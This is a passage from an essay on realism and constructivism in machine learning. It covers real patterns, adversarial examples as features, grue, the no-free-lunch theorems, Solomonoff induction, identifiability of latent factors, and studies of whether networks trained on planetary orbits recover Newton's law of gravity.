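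Ladyman and Ross are structural realists. Like Worrall, they hold that relations can survive a change of theory even when objects do not. Fresnel's equations, for example, were kept after physicists abandoned the ether. Ladyman and Ross go further than Worrall and say that structure is what exists. For them, an electron or a market is a pattern that some science needs for its predictions, and different patterns can exist at different scales.

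The mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for purely structural knowledge in 1928. One can arrange any four things in some order, so if we know only that four things stand in some ordering relation, we know little more than that there are four of them. Structural realists therefore have to specify which relations count. Ladyman and Ross's demand for successful predictions about new cases is a sensible answer, and researchers can apply it to a neural network by testing the network on unfamiliar data.

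### Points of view and handling things

In *Perspectival Realism* (2022), Michela Massimi argues that scientists always work from a perspective, which includes the instruments, models and standards of their time and place. For example, physicists have modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, which helps explain fission. They have also modelled it as a set of shells that protons and neutrons fill, which explains why nuclei with certain numbers of either are unusually stable. Taken literally, the models conflict. Massimi treats such models as ways of exploring what is possible, and looks for phenomena that scientists can infer from data across different perspectives.

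A perspective then affects what questions scientists can ask and how they answer them, but it does not let them invent the answers. Scientists can also combine perspectives. In the 1950s Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson combined much of the two pictures of the nucleus by relating the motion of individual particles to that of the whole nucleus.

Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, ask what connects a concept to the world, and criticise a theory in which natural concepts form compact regions in a mental space of similarities, as green does among colours. Requiring compactness excludes contrived concepts, such as "green if someone examines it before a certain date, and otherwise blue". But the concepts of orcs and wizards are also neat and economical, though neither exists. A mind can therefore divide things up efficiently without finding a division in nature.

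They propose supplementing the theory with ecological empiricism, the view that natural concepts refer to properties people discover by interacting with the world. People learn which sensations follow which actions. Some of these connections depend heavily on convention, such as eating spaghetti with a fork and spoon. Others depend mainly on the world, such as the fact that nobody can carry a rod sideways through an opening narrower than the rod's length. Scientists design and calibrate instruments to reduce their own influence further.

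This is close to Chirimuuta's haptic realism. Scholz and Vosgerau can agree with her that nobody can remove the inquirer's contribution entirely, and still hold that good measurement reduces it, as the third thermometer did in the example of melting lead.

### Features that people do not see

An image classifier that learns only from photographs cannot pick up an object to check what it is, and it may rely on patterns that people overlook. A change too slight for people to notice can make a classifier label a dog as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether such changes exploit features that help to classify photographs correctly.

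They took small photographs in ten categories, altered each one slightly so that a trained classifier would put it in a different category, and relabelled it with that category. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they had chosen the new categories at random, it was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In another version, they replaced each category with the next one on the list, so that the visible objects consistently indicated the wrong answer. The new classifier was still right 44 per cent of the time.

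The system could not have learned to recognise cats from the visible dogs, so it must have learned from the faint alterations. Those alterations therefore had something in common with ordinary photographs of cats. Dennett had allowed for this, writing that creatures with other senses or interests might perceive patterns that people cannot.

Cameron Buckner asked in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) whether these features are real patterns or artefacts of how networks process images. An artefact can still be useful. The pitch of an ambulance's siren drops as it passes, although the siren has not changed. It is a mistake to attribute the drop to the siren, but someone who understands the effect can use it to estimate the ambulance's speed.

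Later experiments suggest a mixed answer. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran produced alterations that fooled a classifier, but a new one learned nothing useful from them, so some of these errors seem to be mere glitches. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested the hidden features with other methods of training, such as filling in missing parts of images. The hidden features were much less useful under these methods, while more robust features remained useful. They concluded that the hidden features are more like shortcuts that suit a particular kind of training.

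People are slightly sensitive to the alterations too. In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked participants questions such as which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. Participants chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

The hidden features help predict the labels of new photographs, so the classifier did not make them up. But their usefulness depends a good deal on how a network learns. Someone who wants to know about cats, not just photographs of them, has reason to prefer a pattern that also works for other kinds of learners.

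### Why do some patterns explain more?

If there are many real patterns, a platonist can ask why some explain so much more than others. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, imagine that Newton could not work out the law of gravity and gave his astronomical data to a learning machine instead. What the machine learned might take hundreds of pages to print. Newton's law takes one line, and physicists can apply it unchanged to other solar systems. Saying only that both are real patterns seems inadequate.

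Dennett can reply that the law is shorter and covers more cases, so his own standards favour it. That explains how to rank the two patterns, but not why the world allows such a short description. Hooker and Hooker also consider a Martian who is comfortable with the hundreds of pages. The Martian might find both versions equally intelligible, but the law would still be much shorter.

A theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield gives the platonist further support. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, cites their proof that, among the descriptions that predict as well as possible, the simplest is essentially unique. Their method groups together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Suppose that in a string of digits every 0 is followed by a 1, and every 1 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. Two groups are then enough,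 one for strings that end in 0 and one for strings that end in 1, and remembering the last ten digits would not improve the predictions.

Shalizi declined to say what this means for Dennett's view. Jones and Brown still seem free to disagree, because Jones accepts worse predictions in return for less work. But if they both wanted the best possible predictions of the same data, and then the simplest way to make them, the theorem implies that there would be only one pattern for them to find.

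Constructivists ask who chooses the language for these descriptions, since that choice affects their length, and they can also ask who chooses the data. Suñé and Martínez concede that any random string becomes a real pattern in a data set made of two copies of it. They answer that the data must come from actual research on the world, but researchers still decide what to record. For example, an oceanographer who measures only the height of the sea will find no patterns in its saltiness.

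Such choices limit which patterns can be found, but they do not guarantee that any will be. Astrologers also choose what to record, and Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them.

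## Whether data alone can decide which pattern is there

Even if researchers agree on what to record and record it without error, their data may still fit rival patterns, as the greenhouse readings fitted both a line and a wave. There are several well-known arguments that no amount of data is enough by itself to decide between them.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the most famous of these arguments in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green, which seems a good reason to expect the next one to be green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. If the date is 1 January 2100, every emerald examined so far has also been grue. If these emeralds support "all emeralds are green", they seem to support "all emeralds are grue" equally well,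 but the second claim implies that emeralds first examined in 2100 will be blue.

"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" is defined like "grue", but with the colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", and could make the same complaint about "green".

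Examining more emeralds before 2100 cannot decide between the two generalisations, since each emerald fits both. An emerald examined in 2100 would rule one of them out, but, as with the greenhouse curves, another rival would remain, this time with a later date.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions and have no such record with "grue". This suits a constructivist, because it rests on the history of human practice. Quine's answer was that natural selection has given people a sense of similarity that roughly matches the world, since animals that generalised badly tended to die before breeding. That suits a platonist better, but it cannot rule out grue without assuming what it is meant to prove, because animals that expected grue emeralds would have done just as well so far.

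### The ugly duckling

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which shows that counting shared properties is not enough to establish that some things resemble each other more than others do. One therefore cannot dismiss grue just by counting properties to show that two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one and a blue one do.

Suppose every bird is either white or dark and either large or small, and birds differ in no other way. There are then four kinds of bird. A predicate is either true or false of each kind, so each predicate corresponds to the set of kinds it is true of. There are therefore $2^4 = 16$ predicates, including one that is true of every kind and one that is true of none.

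A large white swan and a small white swan share four predicates: "white", "white or large", "white or small", and the one that is true of every bird. The large white swan and a small dark duckling also share four. These are "white and large, or neither", "white or small", "dark or large", and the one that is true of every bird. Any two different kinds share four, because a predicate that is true of both can be true or false of each of the other two kinds, which gives $2^2 = 4$ possibilities. With a third feature, there are 256 predicates, and any two kinds share 64.

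So the duckling is as similar to the large swan as another swan is, unless some predicates count for more than others. Which birds are more alike then depends on which predicates are chosen. The natural choice is to count only "white" and "large" and ignore the contrived combinations, but one could instead start from "white" and "matching", where a bird matches if it is both white and large or neither. With those predicates, the large white swan differs from the duckling in one feature and from a large dark swan in two.

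The theorem counts possible kinds without weighting them by how many birds of each kind exist. If nearly all the birds on a lake are either large and white or small and dark, colour predicts size there, and an observer can discover this without ranking the predicates by importance. A platonist can reasonably say that similarity should reflect such regularities. But expecting the regularity to hold for the next bird is a generalisation, and, as the grue example showed, past cases permit more than one.

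### Three breakfasts

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 extends the problem to every possible learning method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who tries to predict each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories. Someone who always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one of them, one mistake in three, two in three, and three in one. The average is

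$$\frac{1\times 0 + 3\times 1 + 3\times 2 + 1\times 3}{8} = 1.5,$$

or half of the predictions.

A cleverer method does no better, because whatever it predicts for a given morning will be right in half of the possible histories that match the past and wrong in the other half. Even after a hundred tasty breakfasts, the next three could still go in eight ways. Averaged over all eight, a person who expects the run to continue does exactly as well as one who expects it to end.

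Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This would include cross-validation, a standard procedure in which researchers hold back some data, test several candidate models on it, and keep the one that does best. On Wolpert's view, this is no better justified than keeping the model that does worst.

### A universe where nobody can learn

The weak point is the average, which gives every history the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier reply by Rao and colleagues that equal weighting defines a random universe "in which learning is impossible". Under equal weights, the chance of a tasty breakfast tomorrow is one half no matter what has happened before. The past is irrelevant to the future, so all methods are equally good.

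Equal weights amount to a strong opinion, though they may seem neutral. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's point that anyone who spreads belief evenly over all endless histories is certain in advance that, in the long run, exactly half the days will be tasty. That person is also certain that no computer program could generate the sequence.

Wolpert also defended his assumption by arguing that, although other weightings are possible, as many favour one algorithm as favour its rival, so anyone who prefers an algorithm has to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that treating all weightings as equal repeats the original assumption, this time about weightings instead of learning problems. They also see little reason to believe that learning problems are drawn from an objective distribution, let alone a uniform one. In their view, Wolpert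 has not given the justification his assumption needs.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, show how unusual a learnable world is among all possible ones. They measure a data string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so almost no long string can be printed by a short program. For a random string of a thousand yes-or-no answers, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter can print it is at most 1 in 524,288. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets of photographs and of tables from many fields, most shrank to well below their original size.

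### Giving short programs more weight

If real data tend to have short descriptions, a learner could favour patterns that have them. Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal version of this in the 1960s. His learner considers every program that could have produced the data, and gives a program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits the prior weight

$$w(p) = 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose the shortest program for the greenhouse line takes 60 bits and the shortest for the wave takes 80. Before any readings come in, the line gets $2^{20}$ times the weight of the wave, or about a million times. Four readings that fit both leave this ratio unchanged. If a fifth reading, at an hour and a half, comes out at 1 degree instead of 4, it eliminates the line and the wave remains. (This assumes exact readings. With noisy ones, the evidence would have to outweigh the million-to-one odds.)

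Solomonoff proved that this learner predicts well on any process that a computer can simulate, including one with random elements. If the shortest description of a process takes 1,000 bits, the squared errors in the learner's predicted probabilities over an endless sequence of yes-or-no observations add up to no more than about 350 on average, so the errors must shrink toward zero. No computer can run the full procedure, because no general method can find the shortest program for some data. The procedure therefore serves as a standard for practical methods to approximate.

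The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for waves, the wave might take less code than the line, and in a language built around "grue", "green" would take extra code. But if a 100-bit program can translate one language into another, any pattern's shortest description is at most 100 bits longer in the second than in the first. Changing the language then adds at most about 35 to the bound on the learner's total squared error.

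A constant of 100 bits is negligible over a million observations but can be decisive over four, because it corresponds to a factor of $2^{100}$ in the prior weights. The constant also has no upper limit across all possible languages, because a language can be built to give any chosen pattern a short description. A platonist can say that the choice of language matters less and less as data accumulate. A constructivist can answer that inquirers never have unlimited data, and that something other than the data determined the language.

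### One bias for very different data

In practice, the important question is whether a single bias suits many kinds of data or each field needs its own. Goldblum and colleagues argue for a single bias, because real data from different fields share a tendency toward simplicity and neural networks have it too. People have often taken the no-free-lunch theorems to show instead that each field needs its own bias.

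In one experiment, researchers converted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, with one image per row and one pixel per entry. They trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network's built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related made no sense for this data, but the network still made good predictions on new rows.

They explain this with an inequality that does not mention images at all. Suppose a learner sees $n$ examples and settles on a rule whose shortest description takes $K$ bits. Then, except with probability $\delta$,

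$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a rule of 1,000 bits that makes no mistakes on 50,000 examples, the inequality guarantees an error below 8.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A rule of 50,000 bits could store a yes-or-no answer for every example, and the inequality guarantees only that its error is below 59 per cent, which is worse than guessing. For the networks trained on tables, the guarantee was close to the error that Goldblum and colleagues measured.

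They also gave the language model GPT-3 sequences of numbers generated by short formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to generate it, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smallest did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, produced repetitive strings far more often than expected by chance, so their preference for simplicity must have come from the design of the network.

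Drawing on these findings, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, advises engineers to let a model represent almost anything and give it a mild preference for simple solutions, rather than rule some solutions out, as a convolution does. For example, one can fit data with a polynomial that has terms up to $x^{15}$ and penalise the higher powers more heavily. In his tests, this model did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same degree, on small and large datasets and for simple and complicated curves. A soft preference for symmetry also often did as well as a built-in constraint, and did much better when the data were not symmetrical.

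Wilson also reports that larger networks often reach solutions that take less memory to store, which supports Huh and colleagues' suggestion that the preference for simplicity grows with size. He calls the reason an open question. Part of the answer may be that simple solutions occupy a larger share of the possible settings in a bigger network. Other researchers picked settings at random until some fitted the data, and found that the resulting networks could generalise about as well as normally trained ones.

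This is good evidence against the idea that every field needs its own learner, but weaker evidence that nature is simple. Goldblum and colleagues worked with datasets that people had collected and published, usually because they expected to find something in them. The columns in a table about airline delays, for example, already reflect someone's view of what affects delays. Their formulas for number sequences used addition, multiplication and division, so the experiment showed that what is simple for GPT-3 is similar to what is simple for its testers.

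The inequality above holds for any language the learner fixes before seeing the data. If the language is badly chosen, the guarantee is still true but useless. Mathematics therefore cannot explain why ordinary languages give useful guarantees for so many real problems. A platonist can explain this by saying that these languages suit the world. A constructivist can add that people developed them by dealing with the parts of the world they could manage.

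The networks' bias also differs from Solomonoff's. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers fail on some problems with simple recursive solutions because they can do only a limited amount of computation on each input. Wilson told Machine Learning Street Talk that deep learning is nowhere close to completely universal, though he considers it a significant step in that direction.

### What the theorem leaves standing

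Without its uniform average, the no-free-lunch theorem supports the more modest claim that there is no universal learner. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald roughly put it, any method that turns data into conclusions by a fixed rule does badly in some situation where another such method does well. *Induction, Inductive Biases, and Infusing Knowledge into Learned Representations* (2020) quotes a 1980 report in which Tom Mitchell already argued that a learner with no bias can only look up old cases.

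Sterkenburg and Grünwald think learning can be justified despite this. On their view, many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that someone thinks might be right. One such algorithm picks the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If the set is not too rich, and new cases come from the same source as the old ones, then with enough data its choice will very probably be nearly as good as the best candidate in the set. Picking the candidate that makes the most mistakes has no such guarantee, so the two procedures are not equivalent.

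This justification is only relative to the model, and according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), no model has an absolute justification. The relative justification also assumes that new cases resemble old ones, and this assumption fails for grue. Emeralds examined before 2100 are not a random sample of all emeralds, so the guarantee does not extend to those examined later.

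Constructivists may say that the model comes from the inquirer's aims. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, gives an example in which it comes from knowledge of the subject instead. A chemist who finds that one sample of a salt forms a certain kind of crystal can conclude that all samples do, because each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. A single sample would not justify a similar conclusion about the salt's price. The chemist's assumption goes beyond the one sample, but it is a claim about salts and could turn out to be false. Sterkenburg accepts that practical considerations also influence the choice of model, as when engineers choose one because their computers can handle it. He objects only to the inference that values must decide whatever the data leave open.

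### Agreeing on predictions

Learners with different biases may still come to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem about this in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). It concerns two learners who see the same endless sequence of observations and update their probabilities by the standard rule, Bayes's theorem. Call their initial probabilities $P$ and $Q$. The crucial condition is that $P$ gives some positive probability to everything to which $Q$ does. Then, with probability 1 according to $Q$,

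$$\sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right| \to 0,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the observations so far and $A$ ranges over all possible events in the future. In other words, the largest disagreement about anything still to come shrinks to nothing. If the condition holds in both directions, each learner can be certain of eventual agreement.

Suppose Ann and Ben keep throwing a drawing pin and recording whether it lands point up. Ann starts by treating every possible chance of landing point up as equally likely. Ben starts by expecting it to land point up nine times in ten. After ten throws with seven landings point up, Ann puts the chance for the next throw at 0.67 and Ben puts it at 0.80. After a thousand throws with 700 landings point up, their estimates are 0.700 and 0.702. But if Ben had been certain from the start that the chance was 0.9, no number of throws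 would have changed his estimate.

The theorem also implies that if $Q$ is the process that produces the observations, and $P$ allows for everything $Q$ might do, then $P$'s predictions approach the true probabilities. Solomonoff's learner satisfies this condition for every process that a computer can simulate, whichever language the learner uses. Two such learners with different languages will therefore eventually make nearly the same predictions, as long as a computer can simulate the process that produces their observations.

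The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement will take. If Ann gives "all emeralds are green" a probability of 99 per cent and "all emeralds are grue" the remaining 1 per cent, while Ben does the opposite, no emerald examined before 2100 will change either opinion. The first one examined after that date will bring them into complete agreement. The theorem also applies only if Ann and Ben record the same observations in the same terms, so a constructivist who argues that inquirers measure different things can accept it without abandoning that view.

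### Agreeing on structure

Learners that agree on their predictions may still explain the data with different latent variables, which is Quine's problem. Researchers faced this problem when they tried to build disentangled representations, in which each number stands for one way the data vary. For pictures of discs, one number might give the size and another the brightness. The researchers hoped a network could find these factors from unlabelled pictures.

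Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this is impossible without further assumptions. A simple case shows why. Let size $s$ and brightness $b$ vary independently, each following the same bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and define

$$u = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Then $u$ and $v$ also follow that bell curve and are also independent. Suppose one program draws discs from $s$ and $b$. A second program can start from $u$ and $v$, work out the size and brightness, and draw the same discs with the same frequencies. No one could tell the two programs apart from their pictures, however many pictures they had, even though changing $u$ alone changes both the size and the brightness of a disc.

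Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. How well a model separated the factors depended more on its settings and the random numbers used to start its training than on the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

Other theorems restore uniqueness by adding assumptions. They establish identifiability, which means that the data and the assumptions together fix the latent variables, except for harmless changes such as reordering them or using different units. The natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell are one example. Another is an older result that if the observations are simple weighted sums of independent factors, and at most one factor follows a bell curve, the data determine the factors. Suppose the factors are size and brightness, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, they fill a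 square. In terms of $u$ and $v$, the square becomes a diamond, and $v$ has to be 0 when $u$ is at its maximum. So $u$ and $v$ are not independent, and the twin program doesn't meet the requirement that its factors be independent.

Weighted sums are too simple for photographs. In a 2020 paper, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved uniqueness for a wide class of more complicated models, provided that the learner also observes something that changes how the factors vary, such as the time of day. In the example with bell curves, suppose size has a variance of 4 by day and 1 by night, while brightness has the reverse. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ is half the difference between these variances, so it is 1.5 by day and −1.5 by night. It averages to zero over the whole period, but a learner who knows the time can see that $u$ and $v$ are not independent and reject them.

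In each case, the learner must assume that the real factors are independent, at least once the time is known. This assumption can be false. Height and weight are good ways to describe people, but they vary together, so a learner that required independent factors would report some mixture of the two. The data can sometimes show that the assumption is false, for instance if no pair of factors comes out independent, but they cannot show that independence is the right requirement.

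These guarantees usually assume that two models make exactly the same predictions, which real networks never do. Earlier work had shown that, for a family of models that includes standard language models, identical predictions imply essentially the same representations if the data are varied enough. In 2025 Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved that models in this family can make nearly identical predictions without having essentially the same representations.

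Suppose two image classifiers both give a 99.99 per cent probability that a picture shows a cat. One splits the remaining 0.01 per cent between "dog" and "truck" in the ratio 9 to 1, and the other in the ratio 1 to 9. Their predictions are almost the same by the usual measure, which weights each difference by its probability. But these classifiers compute their probabilities from how well the picture's vector lines up with each label's vector, so the first must place the cat closer to dogs than to trucks, and the second must do the opposite. Making both classifiers even more confident while keeping these ratios brings their predictions closer together but does not shrink this difference.

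Nielsen and colleagues found the same thing in networks trained on small photographs, where models that predicted almost equally well could have dissimilar representations. They also defined a stricter measure of closeness, and models that are close by this measure must have similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. A platonist who relies on scale would hope for this result, but it comes from experiment and doesn't follow from the theorem.

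### What each side may claim

The defensible version of platonism is that if the world has certain features, such as simple laws or independent causes, and a learner's bias suits them, then the learner will find the structure that is there. Platonists are mistaken if they say that the data alone reveal this structure. Theorems about identifiability show that the conditional claim can be literally true. Whether its condition holds depends on the world, and the success of one broad bias on so many kinds of data is some evidence that it often does.

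Constructivists are right that every learner contributes something, and that agreement on predictions can leave the choice of latent variables open. But it doesn't follow that all contributions are equally good. That would require averaging uniformly over all possible problems, as Wolpert's version of the no-free-lunch theorem does to reach its pessimistic result. Nor does it follow that the contribution reflects what the inquirer wants. The assumption that certain factors are independent is a bias, but it is also a claim that is true of some systems.

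## Whether a model that predicts well has found the underlying law

Astronomers could predict the positions of the planets long before anyone knew why the planets moved as they do. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to show that a neural network has found a law. Planetary orbits make a good test because researchers already know the law that the network should find.

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted planets from the shape of their orbits. He found that each one follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If $r$ is the planet's distance from the sun and $\theta$ is the angle it has travelled since its closest approach, then

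$$r = \frac{a(1-e^2)}{1+e\cos\theta},$$

where $a$ is half the length of the ellipse and $e$ measures how stretched it is. Someone who has watched a planet for a while can work out its ellipse and continue along it. (Another of Kepler's laws gives the planet's speed at each point.)

Isaac Newton worked from the force at each moment. The sun's pull gives the planet an acceleration of $GM/r^2$ towards the sun, where $M$ is the sun's mass and $G$ is a constant. If an astronomer records the planet's position $\vec r$ at short intervals $\Delta t$, its next position is roughly

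$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{before}} + (\Delta t)^2\,\vec a_{\text{now}}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the acceleration $\vec a_{\text{now}}$ bends it towards the sun. For example, in units where $GM = 1$, a planet circling the sun at a distance of 1 might have last been at (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), with a time interval of 0.2 between them. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

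Both methods work for this planet. But if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, someone continuing the old curve would expect the planet to keep circling, while someone using Newton's law would halve the pull and find that the planet escapes along a parabola. Newton's law also applies to a planet with two suns, whose path is not an ellipse. Newton could also derive Kepler's ellipses from his law.

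### Accurate orbits and nonsensical gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system had one to ten planets, and the transformer received their positions at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer learned to predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

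The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its average squared error one step ahead was about six thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive bias probe, which gives a learner a few examples of a new task and tests how it fills in the rest. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends on the state of the system, meaning the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers therefore created 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples whose answers depended only on the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each task by continuing its training on those examples, then compared the copies' answers for other orbits.

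The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different Newtonian states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states. If it had generalised by the Newtonian state, orbits in similar states would have got similar answers across tasks.

The researchers also tested the network on the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find the law that its answers implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct law is

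$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies. For one sample of systems, the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance plays no part. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the search with a very simple learner that received the true state and based each answer on the two most similar examples. This time the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the search method had not caused the earlier failure.

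Three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly did poorly on a smaller version of the task. The researchers gave them 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without labelling the values as forces. Their training text must have included Newton's law many times, so a system that can state a law may still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

These failures are evidence against the idea that enough data and accurate prediction automatically lead to the underlying law, but they are weaker evidence that networks cannot find it. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and a network could simply continue the ellipses without losing accuracy. Kepler also did not find the law of gravity, even though he could build on centuries of earlier work.

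Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on transcripts of 20 million games, and the trained networks nearly always proposed legal moves. The networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike when those boards allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

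A constructivist can cite this as a very strong example of an aim shaping a pattern, since a player who only has to move legally does not need to track the whole board. A platonist can answer that a learner with more varied tasks would need to, and this is the pressure that Huh and colleagues expect to make networks converge. The transformer had still learned a good deal about the board, so a poor score on the probe does not rule out useful knowledge. Training on the games raised its accuracy on a new question, whether black or white had more pieces, from 75 to 96 per cent, although its scores on the probe did not improve.

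### Long memories and short ones

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why the orbit network had failed by adding three inductive biases, one at a time.

The first was spatial smoothness. A network that uses bins starts with a random vector for each one, so the vectors of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of distant bins, and the network has to learn the bins' order in training. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The direction in its vectors that best matched the true coordinate had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate when positions are represented so poorly.

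More data improved the map, but dividing space into smaller bins made it worse. In a simpler test with movement along a line, doubling the number of bins did about as much harm as removing more than half the data. The easiest remedy was to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to small errors that accumulate when a network makes each prediction from its previous ones. Rounding to a bin can remove these errors, but without bins the predicted planets tended to fall into the sun or fly off into space. To add the second bias, stability, Liu and colleagues put random noise in the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers beat bins at every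 dataset size they tested.

The network now predicted orbits well, but it did so by fitting ellipses. The third bias, temporal locality, is the assumption that the next position depends only on the immediate past. The researchers imposed it by letting the network see just the last two positions instead of the last hundred. They then tried to estimate the force and the dimensions of the ellipse from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, a technique called linear probing. The best estimates had roughly these values of $R^2$:

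| Positions the network could see | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The network with the longer memory made better predictions, because an error in one position has less effect on a curve fitted to a hundred positions. Anyone choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked this one, which encoded ellipses.

The other network's encoding of the force is not very surprising, because the force is the only part of the formula for the next position that a learner with the last two positions still has to work out. Two positions were enough because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, while the suns in the earlier simulations had different masses. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its sun is. With suns of unknown mass, the network would have needed at least a third position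 to determine how sharply the path bends.

Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that many quantities may be recoverable from a network's internal numbers, and linear probing does not show which of them the network uses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces should cope with unfamiliar systems better than one that fits curves. That is the main reason to care about the difference, but they did not test it.

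### Gravity from thirty years of planets

An earlier network had found the law of gravity with more help. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues used 30 years of data on the sun, the planets and their larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network computed an interaction for every pair of bodies. The researchers built in Newton's third law by making the effects of two bodies on each other equal and opposite. They built in his second law by adding up the effects on each body and dividing the total by an adjustable number, which acts as the body's mass. They also augmented the data with random rotations.

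The network still had to find the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. Once the network had learned to predict the accelerations, Lemos and colleagues ran a symbolic regression on the part that computed the interactions. The search tried over a hundred million formulas and scored them for accuracy and brevity. The best-scoring formula had the form of Newton's law of gravity. When the researchers replaced the network's calculation with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent.

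The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted from the true paths after several months. This result counts against Duhem's suggestion that simple formulas mainly suit weak minds, and it is the opposite of what Chirimuuta reports from neuroscience.

Some masses could not be recovered. A body's acceleration under gravity does not depend on its own mass, and a small moon such as Phoebe hardly affects anything else in the data, so almost any value for its mass would fit. Such masses are not identifiable from these data, so a longer search for formulas would not recover them.

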